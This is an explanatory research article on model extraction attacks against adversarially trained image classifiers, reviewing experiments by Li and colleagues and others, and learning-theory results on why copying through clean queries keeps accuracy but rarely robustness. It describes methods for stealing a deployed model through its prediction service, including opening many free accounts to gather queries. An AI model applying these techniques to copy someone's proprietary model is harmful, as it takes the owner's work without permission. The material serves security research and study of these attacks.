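# Copying robust models with clean queries: why accuracy transfers and robustness usually does not

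## Model stealing and adversarial robustness: the background

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine learning model by sending it inputs and learning from its outputs, without access to its internals. Many companies sell access to trained models over the internet. A customer uploads an input, such as a photograph, and receives a prediction, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. An attacker can use the same service to collect training data, because each input and its prediction form a labelled example. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats this exposure as a consequence of selling predictions at all, rather than a fault in any one product. The research concentrates on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk,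 Mayer and colleagues, 2025) counts 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers.

Adversarial robustness is separate from accuracy. A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after changes too small for a person to notice. Owners can train a model to withstand such changes, but this takes considerable resources. An attacker may then try to copy the robust model by querying it only with ordinary images. Li, Xu and colleagues tried this in *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, and their copy kept most of the accuracy but almost none of the robustness.

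### Copying a model through its answers

The attacker collects images, sends them to the deployed model (the victim), records its answers, and trains a new network (the copy) to give the same answers. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture or how its owner trained it, and can save effort by starting from a network that someone else has already trained on public images.

Model stealing can reproduce most of a victim model's accuracy with few queries. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a model with 95.75% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker had the 50,000 training images but not their labels. It queried the victim on 4,000 of them and trained a copy using the answers and the remaining unlabelled images. The copy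 reached 93.29% accuracy, and a copy made with only 250 queries reached 87.98%.

Model stealing closely resembles distillation, in which an engineer trains a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher. The main difference is that the engineer usually owns the teacher and has its original training data, while a thief usually has neither.

How much an attacker learns from each query depends on the form of the victim model's answer. A hard label gives only the top class, say "cat". Scores give a number for every class, say 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and small remainders for the rest. These numbers may be probabilities or logits, the raw outputs that the network's final step (the softmax) turns into probabilities. Jagielski and colleagues also list intermediate cases, such as a service that returns scores for the top few classes only. With hard labels, the attacker trains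 the copy as if the victim's top class were the true one, whereas scores allow the attacker to train it to match the victim's whole distribution over classes.

The size of an attack is easy to misread because it involves two quantities with similar names. Seed images are the distinct natural images that the attacker owns. The query budget is the total number of inputs sent to the victim, counting repeats and altered versions of the same image. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the attacker owned 5,000 seed images and sent all of them, with fresh alterations, in each of 200 rounds of training, for a budget of up to one million queries. Readers need both numbers to see that the attack used many queries but relatively few distinct images.

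A real thief may find suitable images harder to get than queries. Li and colleagues argue that queries are not the main limit, since cloud providers give new accounts thousands of free image analyses a month and an attacker can open many accounts. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* argues that the owners who need robustness tend to have sensitive or private training data, so public images resembling that data are scarce.

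A clean query is an ordinary input, sent without any perturbation computed to probe the victim. A query is still clean after a random flip or crop, but not after the attacker has optimised changes to its pixels so that it lands near the border between two classes.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure robustness

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. For an image $x$ that the classifier correctly puts in class $c$, an adversarial example is any valid image $z$ within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier puts in another class.

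The set of all inputs within that distance is the perturbation ball around $x$. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let each pixel value change by at most 8/255, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so an attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers independently. Each change is small, but there are a great many combinations, and an attack succeeds if any one of them makes the model misclassify the image.

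A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attack aimed at that same model searches the ball around each image for a mistake.

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the image, usually with a little random noise added, and computes how the classifier's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) would change with each pixel. Then it moves every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss and moves any pixel that has left the ball back to the edge. It repeats this process, often 20 or 100 times.

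A failed search does not prove that the ball contains no adversarial example, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the loss function. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow even if an adversarial example is nearby. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, a third gradient-based method, and one that uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. For all but two, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was larger than 10%. A robustness figure from PGD alone is therefore somewhat suspect, especially if the defence is unusual.

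The words "aimed at that same model" in the definition matter a lot for stolen models. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested a hardened CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD perturbations. Its accuracy was 50.0% when they computed the perturbations on the network itself, and 86.0% when they computed them on a version of the network with ordinary training. Testing whether a copy is robust therefore requires attacking the copy itself, because perturbations made for another model can make it look more robust than it is.

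### Adversarial training

The main way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The goal is to find network weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $L$ over images $x$ with correct labels $y$, when each image is changed by the perturbation $\delta$ within the allowed ball that maximizes the loss. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels, and moves on to the next batch.

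The trainer assumes that a change of 8/255 doesn't alter what an image shows, so each perturbed image keeps the label of the original. Adversarial training therefore needs clean images, their labels, and a lot of computation. A thief can get the labels from the victim model, so it matters how the thief then trains the copy.

Making a model robust lowers its clean accuracy somewhat. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, while their adversarially trained model had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Results have improved a good deal since. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, but it is a very large network. Li and colleagues used the much smaller ResNet-18 for most of their stolen copies. For that network, *Catastrophic Overfitting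 is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports about 50% under AutoAttack with a fast form of adversarial training, and only a slower method did better in its comparison. Robust models also still lose clean accuracy. Across 96 of them on CIFAR-10, Bunzel found that clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than in ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

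### What a thief might be after

Jagielski and colleagues separated two goals of model stealing that earlier work had often treated as one. The first is accuracy, which means the copy gives the correct answer, $\hat f(x)=y$, on as many test inputs as possible. The second is fidelity, which means the copy gives the victim's answer, $\hat f(x)=f(x)$, whether or not it is correct. The goals conflict when the victim is wrong, because a faithful copy should repeat the error. Accuracy suits someone who wants to use or sell the model, while fidelity suits someone who wants to study it before attacking it, since an adversarial example that fools a close copy is more likely to fool the victim too.

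Li and colleagues added robustness as a third goal. The thief wants the copy's answer to stay correct for every input in the perturbation ball, or at least for those that a strong attack tests.

A high fidelity score reveals little about a copy's robustness unless one knows which inputs went into it. Reported fidelity is agreement with the victim on a sample of inputs, nearly always clean test images, and agreement on other inputs can be much lower. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, on small pictures of clothing and with a victim that had no special hardening, copies agreed with the victim on 93.4% of test images and on 67.1% of adversarially perturbed ones. A copy that agrees with the victim on every possible input, which they call functionally equivalent, has exactly the victim's robust accuracy. But they also proved that copying some networks this exactly requires a number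 of queries exponential in the network's width, and their own method for doing it works only on networks with a single hidden layer and needs very precise logits.

The usual reason given for stealing robustness in particular is that it takes a lot of computation to produce. On one graphics card, *Ignition Phase* (2025) timed a pass through the training data at 19 seconds for ordinary training and 124 seconds for adversarial training with 20-step PGD. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated that the more common 10-step version takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Their best model reached 74% under AutoAttack after training on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All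 You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves the results of adversarial training less than those of standard training. Robust learning also tends to need more examples, which may be harder for a thief to replace than the computation.

The part of this argument about computation is weaker than it looks, though. Li and colleagues designed an attack that recovers some robustness by using specially constructed queries. In their timings, one pass over 5,000 images took 19 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for plain adversarial training on the same number of images with the same network. The attack also has to search for perturbations, so it saves no time per image. A thief can save computation only by using less data than the owner did or by settling for a smaller network.

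### Two versions of the claim

People often say that clean queries cannot steal robustness. Li and colleagues make a strong version of this claim, citing earlier work as proof that nobody can obtain a robust model from clean data alone. Their statement can mean two importantly different things.

The narrow version of the claim is that a copy will not be robust if the attacker sends the victim clean inputs and trains the copy in the standard way, by fitting it to the victim's answers on those inputs. Li and colleagues measured robust accuracy close to zero in this setting.

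In the wide version, the attacker still sends only clean inputs but may train the copy by any method, including adversarial training. The claim is that even then the copy will not be robust.

The narrow claim is usually true, but not always. *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) reports that copies of adversarially trained victims withstood attacks better than copies of ordinary victims, and the outcome depends a good deal on whether the victim returns hard labels or scores. The wide claim is false, because adversarial training requires clean images with labels, and a victim that answers clean queries supplies the labels. Li and colleagues ran this attack as one of their baselines. The copy's robust accuracy rose well above zero and then decayed during training, and its clean accuracy suffered, which they attribute mainly to the attacker having only 5,000 images. The open question for the wide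 version is how much robustness an attacker can get from a given number of images.

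## What happens when a robust classifier is copied with ordinary images

The main evidence for the narrow version of the claim comes from one set of experiments. Li and colleagues copied an adversarially trained classifier using ordinary images and ordinary training, then attacked the copy.

### The clean-query experiment

Li and colleagues adversarially trained the victim, a fairly small 18-layer convolutional network called ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They split the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in half, giving the attacker 5,000 without labels as seed images and using the other 5,000 to test the copy. The victim had not been trained on the attacker's images, but they were of exactly the same kind as its training data, which is a generous assumption about what an attacker would have.

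The copy, also a ResNet-18, started from a network trained in the ordinary way on Tiny-ImageNet, a public collection of small photographs in 200 classes. On each of the 200 passes over the seed images, the attacker altered them only by cropping, randomly flipping and rotating them, and adding noise, so the queries still count as clean.

Li and colleagues ran the attack once with hard labels and once with scores. The table shows results for the copies at the end of training. The last row is for a copy made from the same 5,000 images with the paper's own boundary-query attack, in which the attacker first shifts each image towards a point where the copy's class prediction is uncertain.

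| Model | Clean accuracy | Agreement with victim on clean test images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.92% | – | 51.62% | 47.90% |
| Copy, clean queries, hard labels | 74.12% | 81.58% | 3.22% | 1.92% |
| Copy, clean queries, scores | 75.84% | 82.22% | 1.80% | 0.36% |
| Copy, boundary queries, hard labels | 71.50% | 82.34% | 29.76% | 29.12% |

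The hard-label copy classified 3,706 of the 5,000 test images correctly before the attack and 96 after AutoAttack. The copy trained on scores went from 3,792 to 18. A classifier that gave every image the same label would do better under attack, since it would be right on about 10% of images no matter how the pixels changed.

The boundary-query copy in the last row of the table serves as a control. It had the same architecture, starting network and seed images as the clean-query copies, so none of these can explain why those copies were so fragile. All three copies also had nearly the same fidelity score, meaning they agreed with the victim on clean test images about equally often, but their AutoAttack accuracies were 0.36%, 1.92% and 29.12%.

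Over 200 passes, the attacker collected the victim's outputs on up to 200 randomly noised versions of each seed image, and the copy still had almost no robustness. Noisy versions of an image are evidently no substitute for the worst-case perturbations that an attack searches for.

Stopping the training earlier would not have helped. Li and colleagues also recorded the copy when it was most robust under PGD. With hard labels, that copy had only 58.74% clean accuracy and 3.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. Selecting for robustness alone can also pick a useless model. In one run where the copy was a VGG network (an older convolutional design), the "most robust" model scored 10% on clean images and under every attack, as one would expect if it gave every image the same label.

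Training on scores instead of hard labels gave the copy slightly more clean accuracy but even less robustness. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in most of the other methods they compared. They suggest that a robust victim's predictions are more uncertain, which makes its scores harder to learn from directly. This is a guess, and it fits poorly with the higher clean accuracy of the copies trained on scores. Robustness was so close to zero in both cases that the difference matters little for an attacker.

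The result also holds for other pairs of networks. Li and colleagues tested victims built as wide ResNets, which have more channels in each layer, and victims trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust accuracy. Their adversarially trained wide ResNet had 86.86% clean accuracy and 50.92% under AutoAttack. A wide ResNet copy trained on its scores reached 80.60% clean accuracy, closer to its victim than the smaller copies came to theirs, but only 0.16% under AutoAttack. VGG copies did slightly better under attack, and one trained on hard labels from a TRADES victim kept 5.42%.

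The copies did keep some resistance to smaller perturbations. Li and colleagues also tested perturbations with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of at most 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that length spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would move each value by about 2.3/255, well below the usual limit of 8/255. Under 20-step PGD with the smaller limit, accuracy was 28.74% for the hard-label copy, 24.38% for the copy trained on scores, and 49.48% for the boundary-query copy. The description "close to zero" therefore applies to accuracy under the standard limit but is too strong for smaller perturbations. It isn't clear that the remaining resistance came from the victim, because the test included no copy of an ordinary victim for comparison, and training on noisy images may account for some of it.

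Choosing the clean images more cleverly did not help either. In Knockoff Nets, a method that Orekondy and colleagues published in 2019, the attacker picks natural images from a large collection, using the current state of the copy to decide which to send next. When Li and colleagues tried it with hard labels on the same victim, the copy had high clean accuracy but close to 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. They used only this one attack, but a stronger one could only have lowered the figure. A more serious limitation is that Knockoff Nets had only part of the CIFAR-10 test set to choose from, while its supposed advantage lies in searching a huge pool.

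No one appears to have repeated the clean-query experiment on larger images or on newer architectures such as vision transformers. The closest follow-up, *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, used a very similar victim (82.57% clean accuracy and 47.91% under AutoAttack) and stayed with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It reran the boundary-query attack of Li and colleagues and got 28.33% under AutoAttack, close to the original figure, but its comparison did not include a plain clean-query copy. The near-zero figures therefore come from one team's experiments on 32 × 32 pixel images, although those experiments covered several victims and copy architectures.

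### What the two cited papers establish

Li and colleagues write that past works "have proved that it is impossible to obtain a robust model" from clean data alone, but neither of the two papers they cite for this contains such a proof.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, studied paths between trained networks. A network's weights are a long list of numbers, so one can treat two networks of the same architecture as two points and draw a curve between them. Every point on the curve is then a network too. Earlier researchers had found that one can usually bend the curve so that all the networks along it classify about as well as the two at the ends, a property known as mode connectivity. Zhao and colleagues used the curve

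$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the two end networks and $\theta$ is a third set of weights that controls the bend. They chose $\theta$ by ordinary training on clean images, minimizing the average loss of the networks along the curve.

Most of their paper uses such curves to repair tampered networks, but one part deals with adversarial examples. For that part, the researchers connected three pairs of networks: two ordinary ones, an ordinary and a robust one, and two robust ones. They then ran 10-step PGD against nine networks along each curve. The loss on clean images stayed low throughout, but the loss under attack peaked between the ends, even when both ends were robust.

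The curve between two robust networks is the most relevant to stealing. The networks in the middle came from ordinary training on clean images. They had about the same clean loss as the robust networks at the ends but were easier to fool. A low clean loss evidently doesn't distinguish robust networks from fragile ones, and a search guided only by that loss can lead from one to the other. This is decent evidence for the narrow claim, but it comes from a few curves between particular networks and doesn't cover every model someone could train on clean data.

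The paper's one formal proposition is about something else. It assumes that the clean loss is constant along the curve and that a second-order approximation describes the loss well near each image $x$. The proposition then relates the worst loss in the perturbation ball to a measure of curvature:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(w(t),\,x+\delta\big) \;\sim\; \lambda_{\max}(t).$$

Here $w(t)$ is the network at point $t$ on the curve, and $\lambda_{\max}(t)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of its loss with respect to the pixels. Roughly, this eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss can bend upwards as one moves away from the image. The relation holds more closely when the direction of steepest increase lines up better with the direction of greatest curvature. The proposition helps to explain which networks on the curve are easy to attack, but it doesn't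 establish what kind of training can produce a robust one. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the hump only that robust models cannot be had without additional costs, not that they are impossible.

The second citation is less relevant, because the paper did not test the statement that Li and colleagues attribute to it. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) tried to improve adversarial training by using more varied images. They pasted patches of one training image into another and added a million artificial images from a generative model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. With both techniques, their robust accuracy reached 64.20%, compared with 57.14% for the previous best model trained without outside data. They used TRADES to train all the networks they were trying to make robust. They also trained an ordinary classifier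 on clean images, but only to label the artificial ones.

An appendix to the paper suggests otherwise. Rebuffi and colleagues labelled images with an ordinary classifier that had 95.68% clean accuracy and no special robustness, then adversarially trained a robust network on those images. The appendix gives three conditions that should be sufficient for this to work, given unlimited network size and computation: the labelling classifier is accurate, the generator rarely produces an image that is an adversarial example for that classifier, and the generator has some chance of producing any real image.

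This argument uses labels only for unperturbed images, and the classifier that supplies them need not be robust. A victim's answers to clean queries are the same kind of label, so the appendix is another argument against the broad version of the claim. Its conditions are idealized, and Rebuffi and colleagues do not establish how much robustness is lost when a real setup violates them.

Li and colleagues may have meant only that training without perturbed inputs does not produce a robust model in practice. Their experiments support that claim well, but they don't justify the words "proved" and "impossible".

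### A contrary result that measured transfer

By contrast, *Careful What You Wish For* reports that copies made with only clean queries were "as robust as the target models". The victims included ResNet-34 networks for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of house-number photos. The attacker sent up to 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large public photo collection, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and trained a VGG-16 network on the victim's scores. This attacker had up to ten times as many distinct images as the attacker in Li and colleagues' experiment, but could make at most a twentieth as many queries.

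In the same experiments, hardened victims were also easier to copy. After 15,000 queries, the copy of the ordinary SVHN victim had 57.17% clean accuracy, while the best copy of a hardened one had 65.39%. After 50,000 queries, the figures were 84.29% and 86.76%. The doubts about the robustness result don't affect these figures, because they were measured on clean images.

Those doubts concern which model the experimenters attacked. In their method section, they describe testing all the models on adversarial examples made with PGD and with FGSM, its one-step predecessor, but they don't say which network they used to compute the perturbations. In the discussion, however, they explain the copies' good results by saying that the test examples "were crafted to evade the classification of the victim" and so fool the copies less. If that is right, the experiment measured transfer, meaning how often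 perturbations made for one model also fool another, rather than the copy's own robust accuracy.

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an image has just two pixels, $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, and an attacker may change each by at most 0.1. Both models answer "cat" when their score is positive:

$$\text{victim: } x_1 + x_2 \qquad\qquad \text{copy: } 4x_1 - 3x_2$$

On the clean image, the victim's score is 0.5 and the copy's is 0.6, so both classify it as "cat". The worst perturbation for the victim lowers both pixels, giving (0.2, 0.1). The victim's score falls to 0.3, which is still classified as "cat". On the same perturbed image, the copy's score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is also classified as "cat", so the copy looks as robust as the victim on this test.

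But the copy's weak direction is different. An attack aimed at the copy lowers the first pixel and raises the second, giving (0.2, 0.3). The copy's score is then 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so its answer is wrong. The victim's score is 0.5, so its answer is still right. The copy is therefore fragile and the victim is robust, although the transfer test showed no difference between them. Two models can differ in many more directions when an image has 3,072 values instead of two.

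The gap is also large in real networks, as Mądry and colleagues found with their hardened network. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* reports that PGD perturbations computed on a robust victim fooled it on 31.25% of test images, while those computed on copies made by three earlier stealing methods, which aim only at accuracy, fooled the victim on 9% to 15%. These perturbations were transferred from copy to victim, the reverse of the direction in question, but the results show how much less effective an attack can become even between a model and its own copy.

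It is also unclear from the discussion in *Careful What You Wish For* which victim the experimenters used to compute the perturbations. If they computed them separately on each hardened victim, the victim faced an attack designed for it while its copy faced a transferred one, so the comparison favours the copy. If they used the ordinary victim throughout, the figures for the hardened victims are transfer results too. This would also give a mundane explanation for why copies of hardened victims did better than copies of ordinary ones. A copy of the ordinary victim resembles the model the perturbations were made for, so it would tend to share that model's mistakes.

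The victims may not have been very robust to begin with. The experimenters hardened them by generating a set of adversarial examples and retraining with that set added to the training data. Standard adversarial training generates new perturbations at every step, whereas a network trained on a fixed set can learn to handle that set and remain vulnerable to new attacks. The clean accuracies are consistent with this concern. Robust models usually lose clean accuracy, but the hardened SVHN victims scored between 96.33% and 96.54%, slightly above the ordinary victim's 96.14%. For comparison, a wide ResNet that Rebuffi and colleagues trained adversarially on SVHN had 92.87% clean accuracy and 56.83% robust accuracy.

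The copies may still have been robust. The attacker who made them had scores and far more distinct images than the attacker in Li and colleagues' experiment, and some distillation studies have found that students inherit robustness from a teacher's scores on clean images. The conclusion could be right in some settings. Someone would have to run PGD or AutoAttack on these copies to find out whether they are robust.

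## Why agreement on clean inputs leaves nearby behaviour undetermined

A copy can give the victim's answer on every clean input and still change its answer after a tiny perturbation. The clean-query copies that Li and colleagues made agreed with the victim on most clean test images, but not all, and removing the remaining disagreements would not necessarily have made the copies robust.

### Two classifiers that agree on every clean point

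Suppose that inputs are points in the plane and that only two clean inputs exist: (1, 0), which belongs to class "+", and (−1, 0), which belongs to class "−". The victim looks only at the first coordinate, while the copy also adds ten times the second:

$$\text{victim: } \operatorname{sign}(x_1) \qquad\qquad \text{copy: } \operatorname{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$$

At both clean points $x_2$ is zero, so the extra term vanishes and the two models give the same answers. The copy has perfect clean accuracy and fidelity. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by at most 0.1 can move (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.1), where the copy's score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and its answer flips. The victim's score there is still 0.9, and flipping the victim's answer from (1, 0) would take a change of at least 1.

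For any linear score $w\cdot x+\beta$, the smallest change per coordinate that can bring an input $x$ to the boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+\beta|}{\|w\|_1},$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. At (1, 0) this gives 1 for the victim and 1/11, or about 0.09, for the copy. If we replace the 10 with any other number $k$, the copy still agrees with the victim on both clean points, and the distance becomes $1/(1+|k|)$. The two clean answers are therefore compatible with every degree of robustness from 1 down to almost nothing. Sending the same two points a million times would not narrow this down, since the victim would only repeat itself. Which of these copies the thief ends up with depends on how training chooses among them.

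For linear victims, one can work out exactly which answers a set of hard labels settles. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that a point $x$ is certain to get the answer "+" exactly when it has the form

$$x=\sum_{i\in +}u_i x^{(i)}-\sum_{i\in -}u_i x^{(i)},\qquad \sum_{i\in +}u_i-\sum_{i\in -}u_i=1,\qquad u_i\ge 0,$$

where the sums run over the queried points that the victim put in each class. In the two-point example, this leaves only points of the form $(1+2u,\,0)$ with $u\ge 0$, which form a ray running outwards from (1, 0) along the axis. The labels say nothing certain about any point off the axis, however close it is to (1, 0).

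The same formula gives a minimum number of queries for larger inputs. Each settled point is a combination of queried points with weights that add up to one, so $p$ or fewer queries in $p$ dimensions can settle only a flat region, which cannot contain a ball. For CIFAR-10-sized images, a thief would need hard labels for at least 3,073 distinct images to settle a single perturbation ball, even if the thief already knew the victim was linear.

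### Two meanings of robustness

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the thief wants the copy to do inside the ball. Write $c$ for the victim, $h$ for the copy and $B(x)$ for the perturbation ball around a clean input $x$. The thief has no true labels, so the victim's answer $c(x)$ stands in for the correct one. Learning theorists use two measures of failure:

$$R^{C}(h,c)=\Pr_x\big[\exists z\in B(x): h(z)\neq c(x)\big]$$

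$$R^{E}(h,c)=\Pr_x\big[\exists z\in B(x): h(z)\neq c(z)\big]$$

A copy has constant-in-the-ball robustness (low $R^C$) when it keeps the label of the central point throughout the ball. It has exact-in-the-ball robustness (low $R^E$) when it gives the victim's answer at every point of the ball.

The formulas differ by one symbol, but they require different information. To check a perturbed point $z$ for constant-in-the-ball robustness, the thief needs only the clean label $c(x)$ and the copy's answer $h(z)$, as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues point out in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022). Finding the worst $z$ may take a lot of computation, which is why experimenters use attacks such as PGD, but it takes no more queries to the victim. For exact-in-the-ball robustness, the thief needs $c(z)$, the victim's answer at a point that isn't clean.

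The two definitions agree at $x$ if the victim never changes its answer inside the ball around $x$, but they differ where the victim is fragile. If an attacker in the two-point example may change each coordinate by 1.5, the victim fails at (1, 0), because the attacker can move the point to (−0.5, 0). A perfect duplicate of the victim would have an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero and a constant-in-the-ball risk of one. A copy that kept its answer where the victim changed its own would have a low constant-in-the-ball risk but a high exact-in-the-ball risk.

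Gourdeau (2023) argues in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that the choice of robustness definition should depend on the problem. The constant definition suits classes that lie far apart, such as boats and dogs in CIFAR-10. It suits handwritten digits less well, because a small change can turn a 3 into an 8, and the correct label should then change too.

The robust accuracy figures in the stealing experiments use the constant definition, with true labels in place of the victim's. The impossibility theorems closest to the thief's situation use the exact definition, so they may not carry over to the robust accuracy of stolen models. A thief who cannot reproduce the victim's nearby behaviour may still be able to train a robust classifier.

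### Victims that no clean query can tell apart

Gourdeau and colleagues study a setting where inputs are strings of $n$ bits and an attacker may flip up to $\rho$ of them. The models are monotone conjunctions, which output 1 only if every bit on some fixed list is 1. The learner, here the thief, receives labelled clean examples and can also make local equivalence queries, an unusually powerful form of access. In each query, the thief picks a clean example $x$ and submits the whole current copy to an oracle. The oracle either confirms that the copy matches the victim on every string within $\lambda$ flips of $x$, or returns a string where they differ.

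Gourdeau and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if the query radius $\lambda$ is smaller than the attack radius $\rho$, no algorithm can robustly learn monotone conjunctions for every distribution of clean inputs, however many examples and queries it uses.

The proof needs only two possible victims:

$$c_1 = x_1\wedge x_2\wedge\dots\wedge x_\rho \qquad\qquad c_2 = x_1\wedge x_2\wedge\dots\wedge x_{\rho+1}$$

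Suppose the all-zeros string is the only clean input. A string within $\lambda$ flips of it contains at most $\lambda$ ones, which is too few to satisfy either conjunction, so both victims output 0 on every string that can be queried through the oracle. The string whose first $\rho$ bits are 1 and whose other bits are 0 is $\rho$ flips from the clean input, so the attacker can reach it. On that string, $c_1$ outputs 1 and $c_2$ outputs 0.

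Choose the victim by tossing a fair coin. The thief sees the same answers either way, so the coin can have no influence on the final copy $h$. At the string where the victims differ, $h$ has to disagree with one of them. Its risks against the two victims therefore add up to at least 1, and its average risk is at least one half:

$$\tfrac12\big[R^E(h,c_1)+R^E(h,c_2)\big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12 R^E(c_1,c_2)=\tfrac12.$$

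With $\rho=2$ and three-bit strings, for example, the victims are $x_1\wedge x_2$ and $x_1\wedge x_2\wedge x_3$. An oracle with radius 1 covers 000, 100, 010 and 001, where both victims output 0. They differ at 110, which is two flips from 000.

Clean queries are the case $\lambda=0$, where the oracle's ball contains only $x$. The oracle can therefore only report whether the copy labels $x$ correctly, which the thief already knows from the victim's answer. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2013) likewise treats queries at radius zero as ordinary learning from random examples. With $\lambda=0$, the proof works for an attacker who can flip a single bit.

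The two victims in this proof are not equally robust. Since $c_2$ needs $\rho+1$ ones, it answers 0 throughout the attack ball, whereas $c_1$ changes its answer at one string. A thief limited to clean queries can't even tell whether the victim is robust or fragile. But a thief who only wants a copy whose answer is constant in the ball can use one that answers 0 everywhere, since it is correct on the only clean input and no attack can change its answer. The theorem rules out a reliable method for reproducing the victim's behaviour near clean inputs, but a thief could still get a robust classifier, so the theorem doesn't support Li and colleagues' statement that past work had proved this impossible.

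The argument does not require the artificial assumption of a single clean input. Gourdeau and colleagues note that it applies to any family of models in which two models agree throughout the query ball around some point and disagree somewhere else. One can then shift the centre of the ball until a disagreement lies inside the attack radius but outside the query radius. Neural networks are flexible enough to meet this condition easily.

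An earlier result shows the same problem without any oracle. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) considered two classifiers, one that returns the first bit of the input and one that returns the second. In the clean data these two bits are always equal, and the other bits are random. Both classifiers therefore give every clean example the same label, so a copy of either one has perfect clean accuracy. Flipping one of the two bits makes the classifiers disagree, and by the same coin-toss argument the thief's average risk is at least one half, even with infinitely many clean examples.

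They also proved a much more general version. Call a family of classifiers trivial if it contains only one classifier, or two that give opposite answers on every input. Even when the attacker can flip only one bit, trivial families are the only ones that allow efficient exact-in-the-ball learning from random examples under every distribution. Their proof uses a distribution in which every string can occur, but the strings that would separate two candidate victims are so rare that a sample of reasonable size may well contain none of them.

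This impossibility depends on both the definition and the data. Gourdeau contrasts it with work by Montasser and colleagues, who obtained guarantees for every distribution under the constant definition. Even under the exact definition, a thief can learn monotone conjunctions from a reasonable number of random examples if similar strings have similar probabilities and the attacker can flip only about $\log n$ bits. Photographs are probably closer to the impossible case, because the patterns an attack adds rarely occur in ordinary images.

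### Labels of nearby points and counterexamples

An obvious remedy is to query the victim at nearby points too. Learning theorists call a request for the label of a chosen input a membership query. Awasthi and colleagues studied a local version, in which the learner may query only inputs within a few bit flips of a natural example. They added this restriction because earlier experiments on handwritten characters had found that unrestricted algorithms often produced images that looked meaningless to the people labelling them. A deployed classifier will label such images anyway, so a thief has less reason to accept the restriction, but local queries are the relevant ones for robustness.

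Labels for a few nearby inputs are sometimes enough to determine a function. For example, a parity function outputs whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. The thief can find out whether a bit matters by flipping it and checking whether the output changes. Awasthi and colleagues observe that doing this for each of the $n$ bits reveals the whole function.

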